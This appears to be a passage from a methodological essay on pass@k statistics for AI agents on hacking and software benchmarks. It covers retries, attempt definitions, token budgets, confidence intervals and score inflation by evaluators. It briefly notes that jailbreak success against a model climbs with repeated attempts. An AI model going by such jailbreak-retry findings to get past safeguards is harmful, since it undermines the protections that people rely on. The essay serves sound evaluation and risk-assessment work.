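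$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, and $C\,\Gamma(b)$ doesn't depend on k. The last row of the table has b = 0.25. When b is small, many tasks are nearly impossible and the score rises slowly with k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the chances of success are distributed in this way near zero.

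They use the same reasoning to explain an exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which attackers jailbroke on every request within the number of attempts allowed. Because no request was nearly impossible, none slowed the rise in the average, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

This evidence comes from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, and hacking benchmarks may behave differently. Agents may have zero chance of solving some of their tasks, which would keep pass@k below 100% however large k becomes. For example, in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), all the agents tested failed every task that involved planting a script in a web page, because those attacks needed a browser to run the script and the agents had none. A wrong answer key has the same effect. Brown and colleagues found that one kept a model from ever reaching 100%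 on a set of school mathematics problems.

### Predicting the score for a larger k

Evaluators who can run only ten attempts often want to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. They have to extrapolate the curve, and the obvious method is to fit a power law to the scores for small k.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out several faults in this method. The scores for different k all come from the same attempts, so their errors are linked, and some are more precise than others, yet an ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size. A power law may also hold only for large k. They describe a case in which the unsolved share is the sum of two terms, one large and falling quickly, the other small and falling slowly:

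$$1 - \text{pass@}k = \frac{A}{k^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{k^{\beta}}$$

with A much larger than B, and α larger than β. Take 0.6/k + 0.1/k^0.2 as an example. The unsolved share is 70% after one attempt and 12% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts 0.4% after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, almost seven times as high, because by then nearly all of it comes from the slow term, which was hard to see at the start.

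Kazdan and colleagues propose modeling how difficulty varies across tasks instead of fitting the curve directly. They assume that the tasks' chances of success follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They also allocate more of the attempts to the hardest tasks, which determine the score when k is large. Compared with earlier methods, their predictions were closer to scores measured with 10,000 attempts per task. The method assumes that the chance of success on a task stays fixed across attempts, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from earlier failures.

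It also depends on the beta distribution being about right, which the data may be unable to confirm. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task generally don't determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. For example, an agent might make three attempts at each task on two benchmarks. On the first, its chances of solving a task are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On the second, its chance is 21.1% for half the tasks and 78.9% for the other half. On both, a randomly chosen task is equally likely to produce zero, one, two or three successes, so pass@3 is 75% and the results can't distinguish the two benchmarks, however many tasks they contain. After 30 attempts, however, the share of tasks still unsolved is 3.2% on the first and 0.04% on the second.

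With three attempts per task, we can estimate only the averages of p, p² and p³ over the tasks, where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. These averages are the same on the two benchmarks, but pass@30 also depends on the averages of higher powers of p, which differ.

Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt records that Brown and colleagues had released to study what an evaluator could conclude from 16 attempts per task, given as many tasks as needed. The evaluator's goal was to estimate the share of tasks that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Across four cases, the highest possible share ranged from 1.5 times the lowest to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

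The beta distribution also failed badly in one of Singh and Singh's comparisons, where it understated the unsolved share of a set of school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85. The model had a better than 20% chance of solving each problem except one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. A smooth curve fitted to many easy problems probably gives too little weight to a single very hard one. Singh and Singh don't reject such forecasts, but they want evaluators to report them separately from directly measured scores.

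The o1 results show how wide the uncertainty can be on a real hacking benchmark. If the 22 tasks that o1 never solved were all impossible for it, its pass@100 would be 45%. If it had a 0.5% chance of solving each of them per attempt, its pass@100 would be about 67%, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance of it failing all 220 attempts at those tasks. Ten attempts per task are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

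### Comparing scores with different numbers of attempts

Since retries raise scores by amounts that vary so much, a comparison is fair only if both systems get the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's score of 56% on a software-repair benchmark, with 250 attempts per task, to a record of 43% that other models had set with one attempt. They labelled both figures clearly, but the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek's model was the better programmer, because it solved only 15.9% of the tasks with a single attempt.

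They also compared the models by cost, which is more useful. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total. One attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same agent software, solved 26.7% for $51.

A mismatch in the number of attempts is easier to miss when the scores look equal. Bouchari and colleagues tested three agent designs of their own, running on GPT-5, on 30 tasks from XBOW, a benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. They gave each design three attempts per task, but gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, only one because of usage limits. The main results list all four agents as solving 19 of the 30 tasks.

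For the three new designs, however, a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. The paper explains this, but its table still lists these pass@3 scores beside Claude Code's score from a single run. Over single attempts, the new designs succeeded 50%, 56% and 59% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Code, so the general agent was slightly ahead instead of level. Its lead over the best design is little more than one task in 30, and it ran on a different model, so the result is weak evidence about which design is better. The single-attempt success rate also rose steadily from the simplest design to the most elaborate one, which their identical scores of 19 did not show.

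### Baselines Before Architecture

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) examines the same problem across published results on all 104 XBOW tasks. Researchers have built hacking systems around language models by adding planners, teams of agents, long-term memory and searches through possible attacks. Their papers report high scores, but new systems often also use newer models, so readers can't tell how much the additions contributed.

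Dhakal and colleagues therefore tested plain coding agents with no security features. They planted a fresh random flag for every run and capped spending on each task, with a limit of $0.75 for GPT-5. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, did best of the three agents. They ran Codex through the full benchmark twice with each of three models and compared the results with the published scores of two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

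| Model | Specialised system | Plain agent, average of single passes | Plain agent, solved in either of two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA: 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2: 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 92.3% | 95.2% |

Which system scores higher depends on the column used. MAPTA is 9.6 points ahead of a single pass by the plain agent, but one point behind its two passes combined. PentestGPT V2 goes from 5.2 points ahead to 3.5 behind. Dhakal and colleagues rightly use the single-pass average to estimate what the extra machinery contributes, because the published scores come from single runs. Someone promoting plain agents could have made the machinery look useless by quoting only the last column.

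The second pass also adds to the cost. With GPT-5, the plain agent's two passes cost about $55 and solved 81 tasks, while MAPTA's whole run cost $21 and solved 80.

The specialised systems' lead is only a rough estimate, because Dhakal and colleagues took those scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the systems, the spending limits differed, and about 40 of the targets needed repairs before they would work. Any of these could account for a few points. The effect of a better model is much clearer. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised the plain agent's single-pass score by 25 points, while a second pass with GPT-5 added less than 11. The second pass also added less as the models improved, with a gain of only 2.9 points for GPT-5.5, because few tasks were left to solve.

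### Choosing the runs after seeing the results

Evaluators can inflate a score by choosing k after seeing the results, even when every number they publish is accurate. For example, Anthropic could have quoted pass@1 from the December 2024 test to show its June model ahead of o1-preview, while OpenAI could have quoted pass@10 to show o1-preview ahead.

Evaluators can also raise a score by running several passes and publishing the best one as an ordinary pass@1. Pi, another coding agent that Dhakal and colleagues tested, solved 58 tasks on its first pass and 46 on its second. The better pass alone would give a score of 56%, while the average is 50%. This gain tends to grow with the number of passes, and a reader who sees only the best pass cannot detect it.

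Rerunning only the tasks an agent failed can raise its score but never lower it, because the tasks it solved are not tested again. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks on each of two passes, but only 59 of them were the same. The second pass gained 11 tasks and lost 11 others, so the score stayed at 67%. Had the evaluators rerun only the 34 failures from the first pass, they would have recorded the 11 gains and none of the losses, and the score would have risen to 78%. That figure is a valid measure of the share of tasks solved within two attempts, but it is misleading if the evaluators call it pass@1 or compare it with another system's single run.

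Evaluators can reasonably rerun an attempt if a server crashes, because that attempt doesn't test the agent. They need to decide what counts as a crash before they look at the scores, and apply the rule to successful attempts as well. Otherwise they will tend to look for technical faults only in the failed attempts.

Dhakal and colleagues ask future papers to report pass@1, the variation between passes and, where available, pass@2, along with the budget and the results of a plain agent on the same model. A table of successes per task, like the one for o1, is even more useful, because readers can calculate pass@k from it for any k up to the number of attempts and compare two systems at the same k.

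## What counts as one attempt

Suppose evaluators can use up to 100 million tokens on a task. They could give the agent one attempt with all of them, or ten attempts with 10 million each. They could also start a single run that wipes the agent's memory and resets the machines after every 10 million tokens. All three plans have the same token budget, but the evaluators would probably report k, the number of attempts, as 1, 10 and 1 respectively.

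The table below shows how the plans might do on two invented tasks. In the cipher task, the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the right method at the start. The right method works within 10 million tokens, and the agent never gives up on a wrong one. The kernel task takes 30 million tokens of unbroken work, and an agent that can use that many succeeds 60% of the time.

| Plan | Reported k | Cipher task | Kernel task |
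|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 100 million tokens | 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Ten attempts of 10 million tokens | 10 | 89% | 0% |
| One run that restarts itself every 10 million tokens | 1 | 89% | 0% |

The last two rows describe the same procedure, yet an evaluator could publish the 89% as either pass@10 or pass@1.

Many agents restart only partially. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) tested software-repair agents whose runs could go through ten "relays" of up to 50 turns each. At the end of a relay, the agent summarises its progress and continues with an empty context, but its code edits stay in place. Magnuson and colleagues count the whole run as one attempt, which is right because later relays build on earlier ones. If the software also deleted the summary and the edits, each relay would be a separate attempt.

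### When attempts are independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every attempt has the same chance p and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. A more general formula needs neither assumption:

$$\text{chance of success within } k = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. Putting $p_1$ into the simple formula gives a result that is too low if a failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and too high if a failure makes it less likely.

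Independence applies to attempts at the same task, so those attempts can be independent even though retries across a whole benchmark succeed less often than first attempts, as o1's did on *Cybench*. Retries succeed less often because most of the tasks left to retry are hard.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) studies "static" retries, in which the evaluator restores the original prompt and workspace and gives no feedback. It treats independence between attempts as a separate assumption, because resetting the inputs doesn't guarantee it. For example, a network fault might make a task impossible on half of all days, while the agent has a 60% chance per attempt on the other half. Its average chance is 30%, so the formula that assumes independence gives a pass@5 of 83%. But if all five attempts happen on the same day, the true figure is 49%.

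*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition and are otherwise independent, the true pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed is at least p^k. In the network example, the agent succeeds on all five attempts 3.9% of the time, while p^k gives 0.2%.

The group-counting estimator is still right on average here, provided that the attempts it predicts would share a condition in the same way. But evaluators who ran every attempt on one day would get a pass@5 of either nearly 99% or exactly zero, and they would see no sign that the other result was possible. Spreading the runs over several days would expose the problem.

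Evaluators can also check the order of the results for signs that attempts depend on one another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports such a check on 19 series of agent runs, measuring whether failures tended to follow failures. The strongest correlation between one run and the next was 0.05, and the dependence made confidence intervals at most about 7% too narrow. Treating the runs as independent was therefore a good approximation for those agents, although this check cannot detect a condition that stays the same throughout a series.

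### What a failed attempt leaves behind

The dependence between attempts is often much stronger when something carries over from one to the next. If an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, the simple formula gives a 36% chance of success within two attempts, but the table shows how far the true figure can differ from that.

| What the failed attempt leaves behind | Chance on the second attempt | Chance of success within two |
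|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 36% |
| Notes that rule out a dead end | 35% | 48% |
| Notes that recommend a dead end | 10% | 28% |
| A working login on the server | 50% | 60% |
| A locked account | 0% | 20% |

Notes from a failed attempt don't always help the next one. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted agents on visual puzzles from the same board after a failure. Some agents kept no memory of the failed run, some kept their history, and some got a structured account of what had gone wrong. Across 72 retries in the main test and 54 in a follow-up, the evidence suggested that these differences had no effect on whether the agent finished the puzzle. However, eight of the 15 retries that the researchers repeated ended differently, and the tests could easily have missed a small benefit.

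An agent can also learn from a rejected flag. Suppose it has recovered all but one of a flag's hexadecimal digits, which leaves 16 candidates. Sixteen independent guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, but an agent that remembers its rejected guesses is certain to find it, so the simple formula underestimates its chance of success.

When parallel agents share findings, the formula can give too high or too low an estimate, depending on which p the evaluator uses. Suppose three agents each have a 30% chance of success when working alone, so at least one succeeds 66% of the time. If the first to find the flag posts it on a shared message board, all three succeed, and each has a measured success rate of 66%. Putting that rate into the formula for three attempts gives 96%, although the group still solves the task only 66% of the time. If the agents also combine partial discoveries,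 the group may do better than 66%, and an estimate based on their solo rate would be too low. Sharing can also spread a mistake that makes all three fail.

It is safer to treat a group of agents that share a memory as one system making one attempt. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that runs up to three such agents in parallel. The system solved 39 of the 40 *Cybench* tasks within eight hours each, which the paper reports as a pass@1 of 97.5%. A single agent with the same model and time limit solved 35. The pass@1 label is correct, but three agents can use more tokens in eight hours than one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens.

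Group counting doesn't work when each attempt builds on the last. Attempts 2, 5 and 9 don't show what three attempts would achieve, because attempt 9 drew on eight earlier failures. The evaluator has to run the whole sequence from the start and record whether it succeeded by attempt k.

### Stateful and non-stateful targets

Real attackers can't always reset the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls a target stateful if past actions have lasting effects on it, as when a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. A target is non-stateful if the attacker can restore it or has identical copies, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. The paper allows only one attempt (k = 1) on a stateful target and any number on a non-stateful one.

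An attacker who obtains a copy of a company's software can practise on it without limit and still get only one attempt at the live server. The score for that attempt would be a pass@1, but the agent would be better prepared than in an ordinary test.

Wei and colleagues consider five ways to spend computing power on improving an agent:

- Repeated sampling makes more fresh attempts at the task.
- A higher round limit lets each attempt continue for longer.
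- Prompt refinement has the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure, using the record of what went wrong.
- Self-training trains the model further on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
- Workflow refinement has the model redesign the software around it, keeping track of which designs do best on practice tasks.

Repeated sampling and prompt refinement need a non-stateful target. An attacker can do the training and redesign before touching the real one.

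Wei and colleagues tested an agent that used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model. In the standard setup, the agent made 12 attempts at each task, with up to 20 rounds per attempt. Its pass@1 was 58% on 36 test tasks from a contest for high-school students. Eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, cost less than $36 and could raise the score by more than 40%. If that is a relative increase, the new score would be at least 81%.

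That figure is for prompt refinement, the best method. Repeated sampling also raised scores substantially on all three benchmarks tested as k went from 1 to 10, but each extra attempt added less. Prompt refinement did better with only one extra model call per attempt, so a pass@k from fresh attempts can underestimate an attacker who learns from failure. This conflicts with the null result on visual puzzles, perhaps because the tasks and models were very different.

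The other methods had drawbacks. With a higher round limit, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Training on just 33 successful attempts improved the test score for every k, but training for twice as long made the agent's attempts less varied and lowered pass@k for larger k. Workflow refinement produced better designs, but the scores during the search were noisy.

We can't predict much about current agents from the size of these gains, since the model was much weaker and the contest tasks were easy. The comparison is still useful because published tests allow such different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list values of k from 3 for *Cybench* to 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recommend raising both the number of attempts and the number of rounds until the score stops improving.

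### Larger budgets or more attempts

The newest models' scores may keep improving up to the largest budgets that evaluators have tried. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and Irregular that allowed up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Older models levelled off fairly early, while models released in November 2025 kept improving. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

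AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score 17.5% at 10 million tokens and, if the trend continued, 35% at 100 million.

The same 100 million tokens could instead be split into ten attempts of 10 million each. Their pass@10 could be anywhere from 17.5% to 85%, depending on how much difficulty varies between tasks. Evaluators can't tell from the average success rate whether a longer attempt or more attempts would solve more tasks, so they need results for each task at both settings.

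The right limit also depends on the purpose of the test. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Success rates without the limit were so high that AISI couldn't calculate the measure.

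Changing the number of runs partway along a budget curve can distort it. In its April 2026 results for The Last Ones, AISI averaged progress over 15 runs for three of the older models up to 10 million tokens, but over only five runs from 10 million to 100 million. Any jump or dip in those models' curves at 10 million tokens could come from losing ten of the runs. Claude Mythos Preview had ten runs throughout, and its average progress was still rising at 100 million tokens.

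The agent must also stay the same across attempts that are scored together. In AISI's tests, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. Combining the two sets would give 9 successes in 20 attempts, which is not the measured success rate of either version.

*ExploitGym* shows that a longer time limit can help one model much more than another. In the main test, with a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues then gave Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 solves within the first 30 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau.

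The two-hour limit therefore understates the gap between these models. Claude Opus 4.6 had only one attempt at each task, so it may be able to solve more than its score shows. Twelve fresh 30-minute attempts might have solved more tasks than a single six-hour attempt, but we can't tell from the benchmark's results.

### Attempts by different systems

An attacker could also give each attempt to a different agent. If k agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. Magnuson and colleagues estimate this from n runs of each agent, where agent m succeeds in $c_m$ of its runs on a task:

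$$\widehat{\text{pass}_X@k} = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{k}\frac{n-c_m}{n}$$

If one agent solves a task in two of three runs and another in one of three, the estimated chance that at least one solves it in a single run each is 1 − (1/3 × 2/3), or 78%. The estimator is unbiased if each agent's runs are independent with a fixed chance of success and the agents don't affect each other. Unlike ordinary pass@k, the formula doesn't require drawing without replacement, because it uses only one run from each agent.

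Magnuson and colleagues compared an agent that worked through a command line with one that worked through a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program. They ran each agent three times on 500 software-repair tasks.

| Model | Two command-line runs | Two debugger runs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 62.7% | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.7% | 47.8% | 60.0% |

The mixed pair beat the average of the two unmixed pairs with both models. If the agents fail a task with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the mixed pair's underlying chance of solving it is always $(q_1-q_2)^2/2$ higher than that average. But using the weaker agent is justified only if the mixed pair beats two runs of the stronger one, and here it didn't.

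In a single run of each agent, the debugger agent solved some tasks that the command-line agent missed, which suggested that mixing agents would help. Much of this difference disappeared when the researchers combined all three runs. These were programming tasks, so a mixture of agents might do better at hacking, but single runs can exaggerate the differences between agents there too.

The question of what counts as one attempt applies to *ExploitGym*'s combined result. Claude Mythos Preview had the best single score within two hours, with 157 tasks solved, while all the experiments together solved 239. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may use different strategies and that running several agents could solve more tasks.

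The 239 solved tasks include those from the six-hour runs, so comparing that total with 157 isn't fair. The seven two-hour entries together solved 190 tasks, based on the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report. The six-hour runs added the other 49 because they had more time and perhaps also because they were a second chance at each task.

The increase from 157 to 190 doesn't show that the models have different strengths, because repeated runs of one agent can also solve different tasks. On the XBOW tasks, two identical passes by a plain Codex agent each solved 11 tasks that the other missed. To find out how much using different models helps on *ExploitGym*, evaluators would need to run Claude Mythos Preview a second time with the same limit and compare the tasks solved across its two runs with those solved across one run each of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

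### Retries inside an attempt

An agent with unlimited submissions can submit a flag, learn that it is wrong and try again, yet its score still counts as pass@1. The original *Cybench* setup avoided this by ending the attempt after one submission. Wei and colleagues' procedure instead checks for success after every action and continues if the check fails. With 12 attempts of 20 rounds, that allows up to 240 checks per task.

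Some repeated checks are still fair. A real attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, so an agent should be able to run one, read the error and fix the exploit. But an attacker who finds 30 suspicious strings can't ask a real server which one is the secret. An agent that needs the flag checker to choose between them is getting help that an attacker wouldn't have.

An *ExploitGym* agent that crashes the target can reset it and try again, and all of these tries count as one attempt. This is realistic for an attacker with a private copy of the software, but on a company's live server, the first crash might alert the defenders and end the attack.

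AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Readers also need to know how many submissions each attempt allowed, whether the agent could reset the target, and what carried over between attempts. A few sentences are enough: "We ran ten attempts per task, each with up to 50 million tokens and three submissions. The agent could reset the target at any time. Between attempts, we restored all machines and deleted the agent's notes and memory."

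## Uncertainty when runs are few

An evaluator may use a success rate to estimate how often an agent succeeds on the tasks in a benchmark, or how often it would succeed on new tasks of the same kind. Enough attempts at the benchmark's tasks will make the first estimate precise, but they can't settle the second, because even an evaluator who knew the agent's exact chance of success on every one of those tasks would not have seen it try any others.

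The Last Ones is a single simulated network, so its results can only show how often a model succeeds on that network. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that success rate.

### Three solves in ten

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. The 95% exact interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more solves in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The interval is called exact because it comes from the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate with so few attempts.

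| Model | Solves in ten attempts | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A later AISI post gives 3 of 10 instead, and the one extra solve raises the upper limit by almost ten points.

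The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts and the first version in 3 of 10, but the difference could easily be luck. If the version made no difference, the nine solves would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The versions may still differ, since ten attempts each would miss many real differences. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need more than 40 attempts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other evidence suggests improvement, since the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never finished it.

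A model that fails every attempt may still be dangerous. If it fails ten out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in ten new attempts. The upper limit falls below 5% only after 59 failures in a row. Perfect records are also uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% (the two-sided 95% lower limit).

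AISI's charts of progress on The Last Ones shade the area between the worst and best runs at each budget. The shading shows how much single runs vary, but it isn't a confidence interval for the average. Adding runs can widen the shaded area but never narrow it, while a confidence interval tends to narrow.

### From the tested tasks to new ones

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a hierarchical model, which treats a benchmark as the result of two rounds of chance. In the first round, chance picks T tasks from a large population. The agent has some fixed but unknown chance of success p on each task, and p varies between tasks with variance τ². In the second round, the agent makes n independent attempts at each task. If q is the average of p(1 − p) over the population, the variance of the benchmark's pass@1 score is

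$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{q}{Tn}$$

The first term comes from chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, and the second from chance in the attempts. The square root of the second term is the standard error for the tested tasks, and the square root of the sum is the standard error for new tasks. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

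Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. Each task's chance of success was drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. The agent scored 48%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points for the tested tasks and 7.3 for new ones. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too high for the tested tasks and far too low for new ones. Even with unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks, the standard error for new tasks would be about 6.5 points.

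Evaluators can estimate both standard errors from the success rate on each task, $r_i = c_i/n$. If s is the standard deviation of these rates across tasks, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{tested}} = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{r_i(1-r_i)}{n-1}}$$

For o1's ten attempts at each of the 40 *Cybench* tasks, the uncertainty is 7.3 points for new tasks and 0.8 points for the tested ones.

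The standard error for new tasks assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of independent tasks, which is rarely true. Benchmark designers choose tasks deliberately, and tasks from one contest may share tricks that an agent either knows or doesn't. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

AISI accounts for chance in both the selection of tasks and the outcomes of runs when it estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete. It draws tasks at random from its own results, with replacement, then draws runs in the same way, and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. But only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Resampling these successes never produces a failure, so the method can't show how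 the model would do on a harder set of long tasks.

### A gap too small to settle

On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap is within the margin of error. AISI's margins are plus or minus 8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.7 for Claude Mythos Preview. If the scores are independent, the margin on the gap is

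$$\sqrt{8.0^2 + 8.7^2} = 11.8$$

This is about four times the 2.8-point gap. The data can't show which model is better, regardless of whether the margins are standard errors or 95% limits.

Both scores are consistent with 21 tasks run five times each. In that case, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 72, a difference of three runs. Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's earlier announcement, so its score changed between reports by more than the gap between the two models.

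The scores are not really independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the gap may hardly change. Evaluators can remove this shared luck by pairing: they subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each task, then calculate the standard error of the differences. In terms of the separate standard errors, with ρ as the correlation between the models' success rates across tasks,

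$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}^2 = \text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2$$

If the two models' task scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by task would cut the margin of error on the gap from 11.8 points to 8.4. A correlation of 0.9 would cut it to 3.8, which is still larger than the 2.8-point gap, so pairing probably wouldn't separate GPT-5.5 from Claude Mythos Preview. Pairing also helps only with predictions about new tasks, because the only uncertainty on the tested tasks comes from random variation between attempts, which is independent for each model.

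Pairing is more useful on larger benchmarks. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 480 office tasks in banking, consulting and law, with eight attempts per task. GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% (95% interval 19.8% to 26.2%) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4% (15.5% to 21.3%). The intervals overlap, but McNemar's paired test, which uses only the pairs where one agent succeeded and the other failed, found a significant difference. The same test found no significant difference between GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 24.0%.

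The 480 tasks share 33 simulated workplaces, but Vidgen and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling tasks instead of whole workplaces, so the intervals may be slightly too narrow.

### The Bayesian proposal

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k, because the rankings are unstable when runs are few. They propose a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible success rates and updates it with the results. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, it has three steps:

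1. Before any attempts, treat every chance of success between 0 and 100% as equally likely for each task.
2. After c successes in n attempts, estimate the chance for that task as m = (c + 1)/(n + 2), with a variance of m(1 − m)/(n + 3).
3. Average the estimates over all T tasks. To get the variance of the average, add the variances and divide by T².

Step 2 estimates the agent's success rate after adding one success and one failure to its record. For the invented tasks A, B and C, which the agent solved ten, three and zero times in ten attempts, the estimates are 92%, 33% and 8%. The average is 44%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Unlike the simple formula, this method leaves some uncertainty even when the agent succeeds or fails on every attempt.

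The 5.7 points cover only the uncertainty about A, B and C. The standard error for new tasks, calculated from the same results, is about 30 points, so Hariri and colleagues' interval doesn't replace the hierarchical one.

To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the gap between their averages by the gap's standard deviation. If the result is at least 1.645, they are 95% confident in the order; otherwise they give the models the same rank. The method can also handle partial credit by using a Dirichlet prior, which spreads the starting probability over several grades instead of two.

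The method was tested on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem, by counting how many attempts each scoring method needed before its ranking of 11 models matched the final ranking and stopped changing. On one set, the new method needed 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k needed 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third set, AIME 2025, even the new method's ranking didn't settle reliably within 80 attempts.

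Ranking models with similar scores took far more runs. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time with 80 attempts per question, and 95% of the time with about 200.

### In defence of pass@k

The design of Hariri and colleagues' test favours their method. Their "gold standard" is the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, and they prove that their method always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. So they have shown that average accuracy from a few attempts predicts average accuracy from many better than pass@k does, which is unsurprising. A fairer test of pass@8 would measure how many attempts it needs to reproduce the pass@8 ranking from a much larger number of attempts.

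Even with unlimited attempts, pass@k and average accuracy can rank models differently. In *APEX-Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash led at pass@1, but GPT-5.2 led at pass@8 with 40.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell to third with 36.7%. (The intervals for these pass@8 scores overlap, so this reversal could still be luck.)

Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Training raised its pass@1 by 4 to 15 points in all five areas tested, but at pass@5 and pass@20 the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve without much increasing the number it could ever solve, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

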